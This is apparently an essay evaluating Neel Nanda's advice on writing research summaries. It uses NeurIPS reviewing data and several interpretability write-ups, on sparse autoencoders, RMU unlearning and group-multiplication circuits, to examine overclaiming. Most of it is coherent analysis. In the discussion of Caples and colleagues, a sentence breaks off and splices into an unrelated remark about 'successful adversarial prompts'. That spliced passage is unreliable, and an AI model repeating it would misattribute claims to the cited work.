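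The effect is modest and the confidence interval almost includes zero. The p-value was 0.03, and Nanda would expect many findings in that range not to replicate, although this was the trial's main outcome and not one of many exploratory tests. The result is worrying because the readers were experienced and both versions described the same data. Readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they weren't simply fooled. Yet they were more interested in reading the full article, which gives authors an incentive to keep the spin.

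### What the NeurIPS experiment says about reviewers

Nanda warns authors not to obsess over publication, and says reviewers often favour work that feels novel and exciting. As evidence he links to *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 10% of that year's submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of those papers. About half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again.

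NeurIPS had done this before, in 2014, when it was less than a fifth of the size. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the counts for 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If the committees had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so reviewers did better than chance, but not by much.

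This is good evidence that review is noisy, but poor evidence for the bias Nanda describes, because two committees that both favoured shiny work would tend to agree. It is even weaker evidence about summaries, since both committees saw the same paper with the same abstract, and nobody recorded how far the reviewers read. An author can reasonably conclude that one acceptance or rejection is little evidence of whether an abstract worked. Carlini's record fits this, since most of his papers that won best paper awards had been rejected at least once, and one had been rejected four times.

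### Does a clean narrative invite overclaiming?

The main objection to Nanda's method is that research rarely produces a clean story, and an author who looks for one may create it by leaving things out. This can happen when the author picks one to three claims from a mess of results, highlights the experiments that support them best, or moves the others to an appendix that few people will read. Writing the abstract early can make the problem worse, because a researcher who has already written the conclusion may start to look for results that fit it. Black's guide goes further than Nanda's and compares a good paper to a quest in which the author becomes the hero by overcoming a series of obstacles, which leaves no obvious place for failed experiments that the author never overcame.

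Nanda accepts this danger, and calls the temptation to ignore contradictory results one of the main traps of looking for a great narrative. He therefore advises authors to attack their own claims, during the research and again before writing. They should assume they have made a mistake and try to find it, ask more experienced researchers to do the same, and run new experiments on any weakness they discover. He also wants them to record which analyses they planned and which they thought of after seeing the data, and to show randomly chosen examples alongside the best ones. Before writing, they should verify all the experiments worth mentioning, or at least three-quarters of them.

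He also tells authors to inform rather than persuade. Overclaiming may get more attention, he says, but the researchers whose opinions matter most can see through it. He isn't sure whether admitting limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish. Black warns that reviewers sometimes seize on a stated limitation "with a vengeance", but says authors have to state it anyway.

Nanda's answer works best where a knowledgeable reader can check the summary against the full report, as he can with an application. Applicants have good reason to report bad results, because he may find any they hide and reporting them shows the scepticism he is looking for. In his call for applications, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda also asks for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it, which protects against one-sided stories better than his recipe for an abstract does.

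Opening with a summary works less well for readers who stop there, because they can't see what the author left out. The results from clinicians in Boutron's trial suggest that experience only partly protects such readers, who are also the reason the summary matters so much. Nanda's safeguards also depend on the author, who has the most to gain from a clean result, and an applicant with 20 hours will struggle to repeat three-quarters of the experiments. A modest improvement would be to put the strongest contrary evidence in the summary, next to the claim it weakens. If there isn't any, the author can name the test that was most likely to prove the claim wrong and say whether they ran it.

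## What the advice changes in interpretability write-ups

Interpretability results are harder to summarise than most machine-learning results, partly because readers often can't tell what kind of thing the researchers have found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how early work explained single neurons, while later work explained circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) or directions in a model's activations. "We found how the model detects sarcasm" could therefore mean that one neuron responds to sarcasm, or that someone traced the whole computation. Many readers also don't know the techniques, and a summary has little room to explain them.

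Much of the evidence is also qualitative. One example is how researchers interpret sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent or feature, stands for a single concept. A person or a language model names a latent by reading the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common.

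These names can mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) discusses a latent whose automatic description was "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences with and without the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A summary that showed five English sentences and claimed the latent represented the concept of a living room would have been wrong, even though its examples were accurate.

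### What readers need beside the claim

Readers who see a striking example need to know how the researcher found it. In *My Research Process*, Nanda advises researchers who rely on case studies to sample them at random, because it is easy to cherry-pick without noticing. Existence proofs don't need random sampling. An executive summary rarely has space for random examples, but the writer can say "we picked these three from 200" and link to a random set in an appendix.

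The strongest baseline also belongs in the executive summary. Nanda thinks researchers neglect baselines especially often in interpretability, where the need for qualitative evidence can crowd out careful comparisons.

The summary should also make clear whether the hypothesis came before the result. Someone who searches 10,000 latents and notices one that fires on lies has weaker evidence than someone who predicted which latent would do so, because at least one of that many latents will probably match by chance. The summary should also give the number of models tested, since a circuit found in one model may not exist in another.

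All of this can fit into two sentences, as in this invented example: "We chose the latent on separate data, then tested it on 200 random prompts in each of two models. It beat a keyword search in one of them."

### Four real openings

Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper as part of MATS, with Nanda as the main senior author. Two other write-ups report short MATS projects. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for circuits made of latents. Farrell's *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* reports two weeks of work on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes work at DeepMind by Conmy and Nanda on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

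Farrell's report is undated and the other three write-ups came out before Nanda's May 2025 guide, so the four aren't evidence of what the guide changed. They do show which parts of a good summary researchers around Nanda already wrote and which they left out.

| Opening | Question | Main claim | Evidence | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Third and fourth sentences | Sixth of eight sentences | In words, with a graph on the same page | Last sentence |
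| Caples and colleagues | Not in the TL;DR | At the start | One circuit's score | In the conclusion |
| Farrell | Start of the summary, as a goal | One line above the summary | Figures in several findings | One null result; other limits further down |
| Conmy and Nanda | Only implied | Second sentence | In words | Third sentence, as mixed results |

Kantamneni and colleagues centre their abstract on a negative result from a comparison with baselines. They asked whether sparse autoencoders help people train probes when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training examples. They expected a benefit but found no consistent one. Because the abstract states this expectation, readers can see that a prediction failed. They end the abstract by acknowledging that sparse autoencoders might still help with other tasks.

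The abstract has no numbers, though. It leaves out that the researchers used 113 datasets and two models, and how large the differences were. The main test would also have been easy to describe. The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on unseen data. They then added probes built on sparse autoencoders to the practitioner's options. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose one of these probes for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without them.

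Some of the team's early results had looked better. On 60 of the datasets, they combined the latents' activity across a whole passage instead of using only its last token, and the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they gave the baseline a good way to use the whole passage too. If they had written the summary before improving the baseline, they would have reported a promising result in good faith.

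The abstract slightly oversimplifies the finding that simple baselines gave similar results for detecting poor data. One latent had revealed ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical, and logistic regression, a simple classifier, could find such sentences too. But the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples. Overall accuracy was about the same, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled examples. The result on mislabelled examples is some of the paper's best evidence for sparse autoencoders, and a clause about it would have made the abstract fairer.

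Nanda says he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results in interpretability. Negative headline results may also become more common on his own team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes the team's move towards empirically testable proxy tasks, and a measurable task makes it easier to compare a new method with a simple one.

Caples and colleagues wrote a much more confident TL;DR. In it, they announce a better way to find circuits and report that one circuit with fewer than 20 latents achieved 95% of the full model's performance. The TL;DR leaves out the name of the task and the other circuits' results. One of those circuits had 55 latents, and a task about people's names needed many latents at every stage.

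The more serious omission is a limit on the TL;DR's claim that such small circuits let the researchers quickly understand the algorithm a model uses. According to the conclusion, the method finds only which representations matter, not how or when the model computes something, so a reader who stops after the TL;DR will believe a stronger claim than the researchers do.

The same TL;DR undersells the best evidence. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 9B predicts the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary. The circuit suggested that the model only checks whether the name has appeared before, even if it wasn't a key. To test this, they put the name in the dictionary without making it a key, so the lookup should fail. The model gave the correct error message a probability of only 7.8%. The hypothesis came first, and its surprising prediction was right. The TL;DR mentions only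 "successful adversarial prompts". The report shows one such prompt, which is enough to show that the trick can work but not how often it does.

Farrell's summary is more candid. Its fifth finding is that Farrell could not identify a clear difference between several attention heads in GPT-2 small. But Farrell overstates the third finding, that the features reproduce the attention patterns of induction heads well in both models studied. (An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current word and helps predict whatever followed it.) In a two-layer model, replacing the original pattern with the reconstruction lowered the probability of the right answer only from 0.89 to 0.88. But in GPT-2 small, the head's attention to the right place fell from 0.63 to 0.13.

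Farrell also reports that between 20% and nearly 100% of "alive" features, meaning those that ever activated, were interpretable. In one of the autoencoders, only 215 of 8,192 features were alive, but readers can't tell from the summary how many features were left out.

Mixed results are easier to report in the DeepMind update, because it doesn't combine them into one narrative. It is a collection of short pieces that fell below the team's bar for a full paper. Each piece has its own TL;DR, and people can read them in any order. Conmy and Nanda report that a single latent for anger worked better than an existing steering vector, then immediately say that their results for a wedding vector were more mixed. Picking out the obviously relevant wedding latents made the vector notably worse. They mention only later that most of the autoencoder's features were dead and that they didn't consider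 it particularly high-quality.

In another piece from the update, Lewis Smith compared the directions an autoencoder had learned with random directions. The random ones did very badly, which is good evidence that the learned ones contain real information.

### Two explanations that did not last

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a way to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They recorded the model's activations after telling it that it was a novice at a dangerous topic, and subtracted its activations after telling it that it was an expert. The resulting vector was supposed to represent a lack of knowledge. They then trained the model to shift its activations along such vectors when it read hazardous text, and to keep its activations on ordinary text close to the original.

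In tests by Li and colleagues, the method lowered a model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%), while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Three other unlearning methods did worse. They wrote that steering with these vectors was more precise than steering in a generic direction.

Nanda cites this as a failed explanation. He says follow-up work found that a random vector did just as well, because the vector was large enough to break the model. The method, now called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), steers towards a random target. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue theoretically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

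Li and colleagues showed that their method beat three rival methods, which supports the claim that it works but not their explanation of why. To test the explanation, researchers would replace the meaningful vector with a random one of the same length. A better summary could have put the result of that test beside the main result, or said that nobody had checked whether the vector's direction mattered.

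Other results also suggested that the explanation might be simpler. When the researchers tried to force the answers out of an unlearned model, it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. They took this as a sign of resilience, but a model that can no longer make sense of the topic would also produce gibberish. Scores on virology and computer security also dropped greatly, although the abstract says the method maintained general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science.

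A summary could have helped less with the other case, in which Nanda had confidently predicted a small network's algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. They proposed that a network turns permutations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest when c is the right answer. The clock-like algorithm from the grokking paper is a special case of this one.

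The paper's evidence came from the network's outputs, its input and output weights, its hidden neurons, and experiments that removed parts of it. In the main network, two functions predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. The abstract says that networks "consistently learn this algorithm".

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found a different algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron assigns a number to each of the two permutations, and the numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain position. 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. The team worked extensively to find out why the two interpretations differed, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident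 in an interpretation even in so simple a setting.

Nanda doesn't name the follow-up work whose explanation he now accepts. Research on the problem continues, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) takes its task, model and training set-up from Stander and colleagues.

The 2023 abstract could have separated what the researchers measured from what they inferred. They measured a match between the outputs and the two functions, which any later explanation also has to account for. From this they inferred that the network reached those outputs by multiplying matrices. "Our evidence is consistent with this algorithm" would have been safer than "consistently learn".

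The summary could have told readers which other explanations the researchers had tested, but it couldn't have mentioned a rival algorithm they hadn't thought of. Truthfully saying that the hypothesis came before the result would have made readers more confident in the wrong answer, because an advance prediction normally makes a result more credible.

Later work corrected both explanations, so a summary may help most by stating a claim precisely enough for others to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for the field to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing.

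### The know-how that a summary leaves out

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda says that many of a project's most valuable insights never reach the paper, because the format favors claims that authors can defend. He would like to read how they got a method to work, how their experiments went wrong, what they misunderstood for months, and which hunches they hold but can't prove. He suggests putting this in the first appendix or a blog post. The blog post is probably the better choice, since he says that hardly anyone except "superfans" reads appendices.

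In Farrell's report, the features in the two-layer model each corresponded to a position in the text, but those in GPT-2 small were much more spread out. Farrell tried autoencoders with between 128 and 16,384 features, varied the penalty that keeps few features active, and trained for longer, but couldn't make the GPT-2 features sharper. Knowing this could save days for someone planning to repeat the work, but including it in a five-point summary would leave less space for the findings.

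Bau Lab's *Week 11*, teaching material from an interpretability research group, gives similar advice about openings. It advises against making readers wait until page 6 for the results, and recommends a toy example near the start, such as the technique applied to a single prompt. Nanda's recipe for an abstract doesn't include a toy example, but one would help readers who are new to the technique.

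Bau Lab thinks the few people who read every word matter most, because they include the reviewers, whereas Nanda's equal-time rule has writers spend most of their effort on the parts that more people see. Bau Lab also warns students against ending with a list of things they didn't have time to do, since they get no credit for those. Nanda would welcome a detailed plan for future work, at least in an appendix or blog post. He finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts, though he says he doesn't claim to follow his own advice, especially in blog posts.
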